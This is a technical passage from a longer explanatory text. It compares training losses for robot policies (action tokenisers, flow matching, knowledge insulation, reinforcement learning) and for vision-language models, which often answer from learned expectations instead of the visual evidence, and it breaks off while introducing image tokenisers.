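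Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the tokeniser, but their method also predicts several tokens at once, which changes the training objective, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the tokeniser's effect. Their results also show that performance depends on how designers express actions before tokenisation. A version of π0-FAST that predicted the change from each step to the next scored 94.2% on LIBERO and 76.5% on Simpler-Bridge. Another version, which predicted actions relative to a reference point, scored 85.5% and 32.1%.

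Lian and colleagues ran a stricter comparison, training the same 4-billion-parameter model with six tokenisers while holding the robot data, training budget and chunk length of eight steps fixed. They trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, so LIBERO-Plus tested unfamiliar conditions.

| Tokeniser | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| OAT | 86.1 | 60.7 |
| Standard learned codebooks | 90.9 | 60.4 |
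| FASTer (reimplemented) | 91.3 | 62.6 |
| FAST | 92.1 | 64.3 |
| ActionCodec | 93.7 | 64.2 |
| ActionPiece | 94.8 | 68.8 |

The ActionPiece tokeniser addresses a different weakness from the one FAST addresses. An operator may reach one centimetre further left in one demonstration than in another because the cup stands one centimetre further left. If a tokeniser compresses both movements into the same tokens, a policy that predicts every token correctly will still miss the cup in one of the two positions. A tokeniser can lose such differences and still have a small average reconstruction error, which is the usual measure of its quality.

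Lian and colleagues added two terms to the tokeniser's training loss that encourage it to encode similar movements similarly and different movements differently. Adding these terms to an otherwise identical design raised success from 90.9% to 94.8% on LIBERO and from 60.4% to 68.8% on LIBERO-Plus. The policy's own loss remained standard next-token prediction.

On LIBERO, ActionPiece beat ActionCodec by 1.1 points, or about 22 of 2,000 trials, which could be chance. Its 4.5-point lead on LIBERO-Plus is much too large to come from chance in the test trials, though another training run might give a different gap. The ranking of the other tokenisers is less settled. FAST did better than FASTer here but worse in FASTer's own tests, perhaps because of the shorter chunks or the reimplementation. Each team ranks its own method first. The six tokenisers did not include plain binning, so these results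 don't directly test Pertsch and colleagues' explanation of why it fails.

### The same ideal policy under every encoding

By the chain rule, the losses on the tokens in a chunk of actions add up to the negative log-probability of the whole chunk, however a lossless tokeniser divides it. A perfect predictor would therefore produce the same actions with the same probabilities under every lossless encoding.

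Binning and FAST both lose some precision when they round, so they don't quite meet this condition. But the byte-pair step in FAST is lossless, so policies with and without it have the same ideal solution. The policies without it still performed worse on real robots. The encoding changed what the policies learned, because it determined how much of each prediction the network could get right by copying. Encoding similarly affected the orbit networks, which learned a much better map of space with fewer, wider bins.

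Designers therefore can't judge next-token prediction as a method of robot control from one encoding. Before FAST, policies trained with this objective handled mostly slow, simple tasks. π0-FAST learned the fast, delicate task of folding laundry with the same objective, and its advantage over the earlier policies came largely from predicting the shape of a movement before its details.

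## Robot policies trained with flow matching and diffusion

With a better tokeniser, a policy trained on next-token prediction learned to fold laundry, but it needed about 750 milliseconds to generate each second of movement. Most leading robot policies now avoid this delay by outputting continuous actions, which they learn through flow matching or diffusion instead of cross-entropy. Comparing the two kinds of policy shows which abilities depend on the next-token loss.

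### Why the average action can be wrong

The simplest way to predict a continuous action is regression with squared error. Suppose an expert steers left (−1) around an obstacle 70% of the time and right (+1) 30% of the time. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the mean, −0.4, which the expert never chose and which may hit the obstacle. Its expected error is 0.84, compared with 1.2 for always going left, so training leads the policy to the bad movement.

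Next-token prediction avoids this problem because the model can assign 70% probability to a left token and 30% to a right token, then sample one.

L1 regression minimises the absolute error, so its best prediction is the median, which in this example is −1, a movement the expert does make. But the median can fail when an action has several dimensions. If the expert goes left, right or over the top equally often, the median sideways and upward movements are both zero, and the robot drives straight at the obstacle.

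### Turning noise into an action

Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into an action in small steps. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, mix a recorded action chunk a with noise ω and train the network f to predict the difference between the two:

$$a^{\tau} = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\omega - a - f_\theta(a^{\tau})\,\big\|^2$$

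The number τ runs from 0, where the chunk is pure noise, to 1, where it is the recorded action. The network also receives the camera images and the instruction. To act, the policy starts from fresh noise, subtracts a fraction of the predicted difference, and repeats this a few times.

This loss is also a squared error, so the network still learns an average, but only over actions that could have produced the noisy value it receives. In the obstacle example, the value at τ = 0 is pure noise and carries no information about the action, so the network moves it toward the overall average of −0.4. At τ = 0.8, a noisy value of −0.7 would require noise of 0.5 if the action was −1 and −7.5 if it was +1. Noise of −7.5 practically never occurs, so the network moves the value toward −1. With a perfect network, starting values below about 0.52 end at −1 and higher ones end at +1. Random noise falls below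 0.52 in 70% of cases, so the robot goes left as often as the expert did.

Diffusion policies work in a similar way to flow matching, and *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) describes the two methods as closely related. Both train a policy to match the expert's full distribution of actions, as cross-entropy does. Flow matching is therefore still behaviour cloning. If the expert goes right 30% of the time, a policy that imitates it perfectly will too, even if going right is always better.

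### π0's action expert

*π0* (2024) combines a pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone, with a smaller network called the action expert. The backbone processes the images and the instruction. The action expert receives the noisy chunk, with one position for each future action, and attends to the backbone's internal vectors. Its positions also attend to one another in both directions, so the first action in a chunk can depend on the last.

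In the version that Driess and colleagues built, the language part of the backbone has 2 billion parameters and the action expert has 300 million. Only the action expert has to run repeatedly, so π0 can produce about 10 new chunks per second, compared with about 1.3 for π0-FAST. Each chunk contains many motor commands, so the robot's joints receive commands more often than the model produces chunks.

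The drawback is that the action expert starts from random weights, so gradients from its early errors change a backbone that already works well. Driess and colleagues found that π0 then often ignored its instructions. In one case, they told it to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

Policies with a frozen backbone scored 0% at both putting objects in a drawer and folding shirts, even though freezing would preserve what the backbone learned in pretraining. Driess and colleagues explain that this pretraining contained no robot data, so the backbone's vectors lack information that the action expert needs.

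### Knowledge insulation

Their solution, knowledge insulation, trains the backbone on actions without letting the action expert change it:

1. The backbone learns by next-token prediction to answer questions about images and to predict recorded actions as FAST tokens.
2. The action expert learns the same actions in continuous form by flow matching.
3. The expert can read the backbone's vectors, but training blocks the gradient from the expert to the backbone.
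4. An attention mask hides the FAST tokens from the expert, because they would give away the answer.
5. When the robot acts, the expert produces the movement and the model generates no FAST tokens.

The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_j M_j \log p_\theta(x_{j+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_j) \;+\; \alpha\, M^{\text{act}}\,\big\|\omega - a - f_\theta(a^{\tau})\big\|^2\Big]$$

The tokens x include text and FAST tokens, and M_j is the loss mask. M^act is 1 for examples that contain actions and 0 for the rest, and α weights the flow-matching term. Since the two terms now train separate weights, Driess and colleagues could set α to 1.

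They block the gradient inside the attention layers. The expert's attention output is

$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

where V_b and V_a are the values read from the backbone and from the expert, and P_ab and P_aa are the attention weights on them. As in the analysis of Othello's training signal, sg marks a stopped gradient. The calculation of P_ab treats the backbone's contribution in the same way.

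Training the backbone to predict FAST tokens teaches it about movement, even though the robot never uses those tokens. To predict them, the backbone has to infer from the images where the arm should go, and the expert can then use this information. Without action tokens, and with the expert's gradient blocked, the backbone would learn nothing about movement, and the result would be close to the frozen backbone that scored 0%. The gradient for the tokens passes only through weights that are already trained.

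The choice of tokens also matters. Driess and colleagues found that a policy trained with simple bins did better than one trained only on continuous actions, but worse than one trained with FAST. Using only every fifth time step of the binned actions worked better than using every step. This fits the explanation that neighbouring steps are so similar that the network can predict most tokens by copying earlier ones.

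### What each variant could do

Driess and colleagues retrained several alternatives on their own data. The table summarises their real-robot tests, which included putting objects in a kitchen drawer and clearing a table.

| Variant | Following instructions | Training speed | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge insulation | Good | As fast as π0-FAST | Highest |
| Same, without blocking the gradient | Poor in the drawer task, good at the table | – | Good at the table, but worse after training on many robot types |
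| π0 (flow matching only) | Poor | 7.5 times as many steps | Much worse in the drawer task |
| π0-FAST (tokens only) | Good | Fast | Good at the table but twice as slow; often failed to open the drawer |
| OpenVLA-OFT (all actions in one pass) | Good | – | Lowest at the table |
| Frozen backbone | – | – | 0% at drawers and shirts |

The damage to the backbone may come mostly from attaching a large untrained network, rather than from flow matching itself. Transfusion, another variant, uses the backbone's own weights to remove the noise and adds only small new layers for the actions, and it followed instructions better than π0. Continued training on images and text also protected the backbone and was especially important when the robot had to handle objects it had never seen.

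These tests used only 10 episodes per task for each policy, and the researchers designed most of the tasks themselves. Knowledge insulation has a smaller advantage on public benchmarks. On the DROID robot setup, it scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On the four main LIBERO suites, knowledge insulation averaged 94.3% and π0 94.2%. π0 cleared the table about as well as knowledge insulation when it trained for 7.5 times as many steps, so part of its disadvantage is slow learning. Each training step with knowledge insulation takes about 20% more compute, but its faster learning easily outweighs this.

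Other groups have adopted the method. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to robots in simulated science laboratories, first training a backbone on FAST tokens and then adding an insulated action expert. LabVLA had the highest average success rate of the systems they tested, but because they compared whole systems, the result doesn't show how much the insulation contributed.

### One backbone, five action heads

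A cleaner way to compare losses is to keep the backbone and data fixed and change only the action head, the part of the model that produces actions. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with no robot pretraining, training each version for 30,000 steps on all four LIBERO suites.

| Action head | Output | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
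| Autoregressive | Binned tokens, one after another | 81.2 |
| FAST | Compressed tokens, one after another | 91.1 |
| Parallel decoding | Binned tokens, all at once | 94.2 |
| Continuous diffusion | Continuous actions from noise | 94.9 |
| Discrete diffusion | Binned tokens, over several rounds | 95.1 |

Discrete diffusion, the paper's own method, starts with every action token hidden. The model predicts all of them, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, then hides the rest and predicts them again, for 12 rounds in the main tests. The model is trained with cross-entropy on the hidden tokens, but it doesn't generate them in a fixed order.

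The two versions trained on next-token prediction came last, though FAST, which only changes the encoding, closed 9.9 points of the 13.9-point gap between the autoregressive head and the best one. Parallel decoding gained 13 points over the autoregressive head while keeping both bins and cross-entropy, so continuous actions are not necessary for a high score. The large difference is therefore between the ordinary autoregressive head and everything else. The two diffusion methods differ by 0.2 points, which would be about four trials if each score comes from 2,000 trials, as in the paper's main tests.

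Liang and colleagues attribute the low score to a "unimodal sequential prediction objective", meaning one that can represent only a single peak in the distribution of actions. This is unconvincing because an autoregressive model over bins can represent any number of peaks. Parallel decoding is more limited, since it predicts each token without access to the values chosen for the others. A more likely explanation is the copying shortcut from the star graph, which parallel decoding removes by hiding the recorded action tokens. Liang and colleagues didn't test this.

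Liang and colleagues also reworded LIBERO's instructions and changed the appearance of its objects. In the suite that varies the goal, the new wording lowered the score of discrete diffusion by 0.8 points and that of OpenVLA-OFT with continuous diffusion by 2.4 points. They argue that discrete diffusion keeps more of the backbone's language ability because it continues to train with cross-entropy on tokens. But a version of OpenVLA-OFT that also trained with cross-entropy on tokens had the largest drop, 8.0 points, so the training loss alone doesn't explain the difference.

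### Why VLA-0 does so much better

VLA-0 also generates actions one token at a time, and it scored 94.7% on LIBERO, over 13 points more than Liang and colleagues' autoregressive head. Its averaging, masking and finer scale could explain part of the gap. But if their separate effects simply added up, VLA-0 would still score about 89% without them.

The remaining gap could come from the amount of training or from writing actions as ordinary numbers. A language model has already learned from text that 500 is close to 501, but may have to learn the order of special action tokens from scratch. No experiment has separated these causes. The 81.2% therefore measures one autoregressive design and is not an upper limit for next-token prediction.

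A newer system generates continuous actions one after another and does better still. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *NF-VLA*, use a normalising flow, a reversible function that turns random noise into an action. In each block of the network, it computes

$$x_i = b_i + s_i z_i$$

Here z_i is the input for position i, and the network computes the shift b_i and the scale s_i from the positions it has already processed. Some blocks process the chunk from start to end and others from end to start. Because the function is reversible, the model can calculate the exact probability density of a recorded chunk. Training maximises this density, which is the continuous counterpart of minimising cross-entropy.

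NF-VLA succeeded in 98.35% of LIBERO trials and 72.6% of the LIBERO-Plus variants. It produces a chunk of actions in 74 milliseconds even though it generates them in sequence. The comparison with the other systems isn't matched, but the results show that generating actions in sequence can work very well.

### Regression that works anyway

Plain regression can also succeed. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) introduces OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA trained with L1 regression to predict a chunk of continuous actions in one pass. On a real two-armed robot, OpenVLA-OFT beat π0 and several other policies by up to 15 percentage points in average success rate.

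The scores that Liang and colleagues list for different versions of OpenVLA show how much the loss contributed on LIBERO:

| Version | LIBERO (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, one token after another | 76.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with tokens | 95.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with diffusion | 95.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with L1 regression | 97.1 |

Most of the improvement came while OpenVLA-OFT still predicted tokens. Replacing cross-entropy with L1 regression added only 1.6 points. The benchmark may also contain few situations where the demonstrations take very different routes, which would make regression safer than in the obstacle example.

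*StarVLA-α* likewise finds that a small feed-forward network is enough as an action head when the backbone is strong. But OpenVLA-OFT performed worst in Driess and colleagues' table-clearing test, so a good result on LIBERO doesn't guarantee one on a different robot with different data.

### How the action loss changes the backbone

The loss used in robot pretraining can still matter after developers replace the action head. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) pretrained Qwen3-VL-4B with one head and then fine-tuned it with another. Pretraining on FAST tokens slightly helped a later diffusion-style head, but keeping the FAST head performed much worse than switching to a continuous one. Pretraining with regression helped a lot when the later head also used regression, but a flow-matching or diffusion-style head attached to the same backbone performed poorly.

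So a policy can learn useful information about actions but store it in a form that only one kind of head can easily decode. VLAct addresses this by training three continuous heads on the same backbone at once. Together with other pretraining changes, this raised scores by 7.6 to 21.4 points in comparisons where only the backbone's starting weights differed.

*Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes JADE, a system built on π0.5 that involves the backbone more closely in flow matching. At every step, the backbone reads a compressed version of the noisy action and guides the action expert. JADE beat π0.5 by 8.4 points in simulated scenes with randomised appearance and by 20.8 points on four real tasks.

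JADE lets gradients from the flow-matching loss reach the backbone, while knowledge insulation blocks them. However, JADE's new connections start with no effect on the action expert, and the backbone has its own training target, recovering the clean action from the noisy one. Both methods therefore train the backbone on actions directly instead of relying only on an untrained expert. Blocking the gradient is apparently not necessary to protect the backbone.

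### Learning from reward after imitation

All of these losses teach a policy to copy recordings. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it gives the policy feedback on its own attempts. A widely used method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)\big]$$

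Here Â estimates how much better an action turned out than expected, and ρ is the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. Training makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, and the clipping discourages large changes in one update. If going right around the obstacle succeeds 90% of the time and going left 50%, a policy trained by imitation still goes right on 30% of attempts. Reinforcement learning can train it to go right almost every time.

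*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behaviour cloning trains a flow-matching expert at every noise level, while PPO trains it only at the levels it passes through when generating an action.

*π*0.6* (2025) describes RECAP, a method that stays closer to imitation. Developers train a value function alongside the policy to predict how well an attempt will go. They use it to label actions by whether they turned out better than expected, and the policy learns to produce actions for a given label. When the robot is in use, the policy is given the label for better-than-expected actions. In the obstacle example, the expected success rate is 62%, so labels that reflected the true averages would mark the right-hand route as good and the left-hand route as bad. The policy can then choose the better route without a loss that directly maximises reward. RECAP learns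 from demonstrations, the robot's own experience and corrections, so new behaviour can also come from the data.

*On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys other approaches, such as SimpleVLA-RL, which scores whole attempts and trains on these scores. The paper also cites experiments in which reinforcement learning did better than further imitation in unfamiliar environments and with unfamiliar objects and textures. A policy could achieve this by using familiar movements more reliably, so these results are not evidence of new behaviours.

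Reinforcement learning could produce behaviours that are absent from the demonstrations. Suppose that in every demonstration, the expert lifts a can and carries it to a pot. If the robot sometimes knocks the can towards the pot by accident and this counts as success, training will make pushing more common. Imitation wouldn't, whether it uses tokens or flow matching, because it trains the policy only to match the demonstrations. But reinforcement learning can make pushing more common only if the robot sometimes does it by chance, and a policy that copies the expert very closely may never do so.

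### Whether these robots are still next-token predictors

π0 and π0-FAST can both fold laundry, although they were trained with different losses. π0 did not follow instructions when its backbone was trained with flow matching alone, but it did when the backbone was also trained on action tokens or web data. Control became faster because a large model no longer generated tokens one by one. Parallel decoding also avoids one-by-one generation, without changing to continuous actions, and it cut the time per chunk from 136 to 31 milliseconds in Liang and colleagues' measurements.

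The phrase "next-token predictor" only partly describes these robot policies. π0 starts from a model that learned to predict text, but it generates movements by flow matching. With knowledge insulation, the backbone is still trained on next-token prediction, including on actions, but the network that moves the robot is not. The π0 paper calls each position in the action expert an "action token", even though each holds continuous numbers and the expert generates all the positions together. NF-VLA is like a language model in that it generates each action from others in the chunk and is trained to maximise the probability of the recorded actions, but its actions are not tokens.

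## Vision-language models: image input, text loss

Most of the robot policies above start from a vision-language model (VLM), which receives images but usually learns to predict only text. Gato's loss also left out images. A VLM can therefore reach a low loss while making little use of a picture when it can guess the words without it.

A typical VLM has three parts:

1. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors. Developers usually train it beforehand with a different loss. CLIP and SigLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with captions, while DINOv2 learned from pictures alone.
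2. A projector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into a form that the language model can read.
3. A pretrained language model reads the image vectors and the text, and predicts the text one token at a time.

The usual loss is cross-entropy on the text tokens alone, as *Reg3D* (2025) describes in its work on understanding 3D scenes. The image vectors are in the prefix but are left out of the loss. No term measures what the network has represented about the image, so any training signal for the visual parts comes from predicting the text.

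### How much the image can lower the loss

Adding an image to the prefix can lower the minimum loss, just as knowing the driver's destination lowered it at the junction. The most it can contribute is the difference between the entropy of a token x_i given only the earlier text and its entropy given the image vectors v as well:

$$I(x_i; v \mid x_{<i}) = H(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - H(x_i \mid x_{<i}, v)$$

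Suppose a caption begins "The car is", and four colours are equally common. Looking at the picture can lower the average loss on the next word by up to ln 4, or 1.386 nats. Now suppose a caption begins "The number of legs on this chicken is", and 999 chickens in 1,000 have two legs while the other has three. A model that ignores the picture can already reach an average loss of 0.0079 nats, so counting the legs can lower the loss by at most that amount, about 175 times less than checking the colour can.

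If the text doesn't name the animal, the model has to use the picture, but it doesn't have to count the legs. It can recognise a chicken and recall that chickens have two legs. On ordinary photographs this rule has the same loss as counting, just as the lamp rule matched the object rule for the robot gripper.

*Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) argues that text-only training biases a model towards discarding visual information that the text doesn't need, but the loss doesn't reward discarding it. The encoder brings information from its own pretraining, and the Othello networks encoded squares they didn't need to predict the next move. A VLM might therefore contain the visual information needed for a task and still fail to use it.

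### The full model against its own encoder

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing VLMs with their own image encoders on six visual tasks. In one task, a dot marks part of an object in one picture, such as an animal's left leg. The model has to choose which of four dots in a second picture marks the same part on another animal.

To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector at the first dot with its vectors at the other four and chose the dot with the most similar vector. They made similar direct comparisons for the other tasks except depth, where they trained an extra network to read distances from the encoder. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv2 and for a VLM built on it.

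| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 25 |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 25 |
| Choosing the closer object | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 50 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 25 |
| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 50 |
| Finding the odd 3D object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 25–33 |

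The full model did little better with the picture than with a blank image, and sometimes did worse. VLMs built on three other encoders also performed much worse than the encoders themselves.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where performance drops. The direct comparison still worked on vectors from the projector and most layers of the language model, so the information was present there. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly, which suggests that unclear instructions were not the main problem. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting 16.7 million parameters each time. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model helped most. It also increased attention to the marked points and reduced the model's preference for particular answer letters.

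The comparison somewhat favours the encoder, because the researchers supplied the method of comparing vectors, whereas the VLM had to work out a method from the question. The main VLMs were also unusual. Fu and colleagues report that only the projector was trained on images and text, while the vision encoder and language model were frozen, so the language models had not been trained to use images. But three widely used VLMs with more extensive training, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, also did worse than their encoders.

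### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models count what is in a picture or recall what is usually there. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini original and altered pictures of familiar things and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models answered every question about the original pictures correctly but did badly on the altered ones.

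| Pictures | Alteration | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3 |
| Logos | Changed stripes, circles or other elements | 6.1 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4 |
| Chess positions | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3 |
| Optical illusions (yes or no) | Originals and versions with the opposite answer | 50.9 |

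The models averaged 17.05% across the seven groups, and 75.7% of all answers matched the familiar version. Their perfect scores on the originals don't show that they can count, since recall could produce the same answers. Some changes were hard to see, but human participants working under a time limit still scored between about 45% and 96%, far better than the models.

Other results suggest that recognising the subject triggers the familiar answer. Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.1% and more than halved the share of familiar answers. Printing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by two to six points.

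A linear probe on VLM image encoders got 95.3% on the leg-counting task, so those encoders had the information. The internals of the five commercial models are not public, so the probe can't show that their encoders had it too. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites later work that attributes the counting problem to the step that turns visual information into number words.

Memorised facts can't explain the failures on the patterned grids, because Vo and colleagues invented those grids. Over half of the wrong answers followed the pattern in the surrounding cells. The models seem to rely on whatever makes an answer predictable, including the rest of the picture. McCoy and colleagues found a similar preference for probable answers in text models.

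### Newer models and things without names

The failures persisted in later models, though the gap has narrowed on some tasks. Vo and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok-4. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested open and commercial models on paired original and altered pictures and found that visual tools did not reliably stop the models from following expectations. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models kept the same answer when a change to an optical illusion reversed the correct one.

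*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the matching test with newer open models and tested whether having a name for the thing being matched affects the results. It divided over 23,000 questions about object parts by whether the part has a common name, as a bicycle pedal does, or lacks one, like the joint between two tubes of the frame. It also compared stars and circles with randomly generated squiggles, and celebrities with unknown faces. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would score 25%.

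| Target | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Comparison of internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named object part | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed object part | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shape | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggle | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrity face | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown face | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The model's best answers came within 3.3 points of the accuracy achieved by comparing its internal vectors when the part had a name, but fell 13.7 points short when it did not. Written reasoning helped when the model could name the part in both pictures and match the words. It lowered accuracy on squiggles by 19.4 points because the model reasoned from descriptions that were often wrong. The face results are weaker evidence that names matter, because unknown faces were also harder to match from this model's internal vectors, and the gap in accuracy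 between the vectors and the answers was about the same for known and unknown faces.

These results are consistent with training on a text loss. A caption often depends on whether a shape is a star or a circle, but rarely on which of two squiggles it is. When Shahgir and colleagues taught the model arbitrary names for the squiggles, it got better at matching them. Fine-tuning the model directly on matching helped more, even though its internal vectors were then less associated with distinct words than after it learned the names. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a shortcut from its usual training, and that the architecture does not prevent visual comparison.

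Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, examined what happens when the text suggests a wrong answer. In one example, the picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete "Some women are playing". A model that sees only the text may choose volleyball. In all five models tested, a stronger preference for the text-only guess was associated with lower accuracy once the picture was added.

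Fang and colleagues also asked simple yes-or-no questions about each picture. When Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong guess, it still confirmed the correct activity in 92.9% of cases, and who was doing what in 87.5%. It rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, in only 16.1%. The researchers infer that language can override evidence the model has recognised. But the right answer was always yes for the first two kinds of question and always no for the third. A model that tends to say yes would produce the same pattern, so the high scores may overstate what it recognised.

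Shahgir, Fang and their colleagues used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so their numbers don't show how often the strongest commercial systems make these errors.

### Learning depth from text

Judging distance is a good test of how much a model can learn about space from text, because ordinary captions rarely mention it. In *Unlocking Dense Metric Depth Estimation in VLMs*, Yu, Qu and colleagues (2026) marked a point in a picture and asked models how many metres away it was. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 25% of the true distance. GPT-5.5 averaged 40.7% correct over nine datasets, up from 27.3% for the older GPT-4o. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 9.7%, less than the 15.7% a model would get by always answering two metres.

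Yu and colleagues blame text-only training, which they say constrains detailed visual perception too little. But Cai, Yeh and colleagues, in *DepthLM*, had already trained a standard VLM to give accurate distances in words, without changing its architecture or adding a visual loss. They identified two obstacles: pictures from different cameras can look alike while showing different distances, and models have trouble finding a pixel from its coordinates. They marked the pixel on the picture, and trained with as few as one labelled pixel per picture.

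DepthLM averaged 73.0% in the tests by Yu and colleagues. On the five datasets where they also list nine specialised vision models, it averaged about 71%, better than six of the nine. A text loss can therefore teach precise spatial skills when the training answers require them. But the training also made the model less general, since Yu and colleagues report that it gives a distance whatever the instruction.

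Evidence for reinforcement learning is more limited. Cai and colleagues found it less efficient than ordinary supervised training for depth. In Vo and colleagues' tests, the three models trained to reason at length scored 27% to 44% on altered chess positions, against about 9% for the other two. The reasoning models' advantage across all seven groups was small, and the models differed in many other ways.

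### Adding a loss on the picture

Yu and colleagues attached a small network, called a depth head, to Qwen3-VL and trained it to output the distance of every pixel. The full training loss was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{depth}}$$

where α sets the weight of the depth error. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 86.8%, and its scores on general visual questions hardly changed.

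In an earlier stage of the same experiment, the researchers froze Qwen3-VL and trained only the depth head. This reached about 75% on four datasets, compared with about 8% when the unmodified model answered in words. It still reached about 73% when the head could read only the language model's layers. The head has 34 million parameters and was trained on depth labels, so part of this result, including the correct scale, comes from what the head learned. But it could recover distances only if the frozen model's vectors already contained information about them.

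Other methods train the language model's image vectors without distance labels. *Perceiving Beyond Language Priors* (2025) adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{visual}} = \big\|\,A(X) - h_v\,\big\|^2$$

where A(X) is a description of picture X from a second image encoder and h_v is the language model's output at the image positions. To lower this loss, the model has to keep visual details whether or not the caption mentions them. *Seeing Beyond Words* (2025) hides parts of the picture and trains the model to predict their features from the visible parts. A third approach is to reconstruct the picture itself, but *DV-SFT* (2026) warns that the fine detail this requires can conflict with the more abstract features useful for language.

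### Loss, data or architecture

The encoders did well on their own, so they can't explain most of the gap that Fu and colleagues found. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about judging the slant of a surface. In four VLMs with different encoders, linear probes found the needed information before it reached the language model, and the paper places the problem where vision connects to language. But image processing does explain some failures. In *SemVink* (2025), models missed content hidden in an optical illusion at full resolution but recognised it when researchers shrank the picture, even though the training loss was the same in both cases.

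The experiments that change only the training examples are the most informative about the text loss. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model on visual questions, and Shahgir and colleagues taught it names for squiggles. Performance improved without an image loss or a new architecture, so a model trained to predict text can learn to compare images. But the loss still affects which data are useful. Under a text loss, a captioned photograph teaches the model only about details that help predict the caption, while an image loss can also make use of details that nobody described.

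Some of the failure also arises when the model is used. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved accuracy in four model families without further training by highlighting the relevant parts of the picture. Examples in the prompt may also help, as *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) argues, but Vo and colleagues found that showing models other altered pictures did not help.

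Training a model with a loss on pictures may not remove its preference for familiar things either. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi logo with five circles, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports that researchers accepted 36.4% of the generated pictures with unusual counts but 90.2% of those with unusual shapes, although they rejected some pictures for poor quality or ambiguity.

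Comparing DepthLM with the model that has a depth head doesn't show how much the loss matters, because the two also differ in size, starting model and training data. A direct test would train two copies of one VLM on the same captioned photographs, adding a loss on the image for only one of them, and then ask both to count the legs in a picture of a five-legged dog.

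## Image and video generators: token prediction compared with diffusion

An image generator has to produce a picture, whereas a vision-language model only has to predict words about one. Most image generators use one of two methods. Some turn the picture into tokens and learn to predict them one after another, like text. Others use diffusion, as some robot policies do for actions, and learn to remove noise from the whole picture. Both methods produce good images and video, so comparing them shows how much these abilities depend on the next-token loss.

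### Turning a picture into a sequence

Most image tokenisers rely on a codebook, a numbered list of vectors that the tokeniser learns from pictures. They work in three steps:

1. An encoder network reduces the picture to a grid of vectors, one for each small area.
2. Software replaces each vector with the most similar one in the codebook. The number of that entry is the token.
3. To turn tokens back into a picture, software looks up their vectors and a decoder network converts the grid into pixels.

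For an area with vector z and a codebook with entries e_1 to e_K, the token is

$$k = \arg\min_{j}\ \|z - e_j\|^2$$

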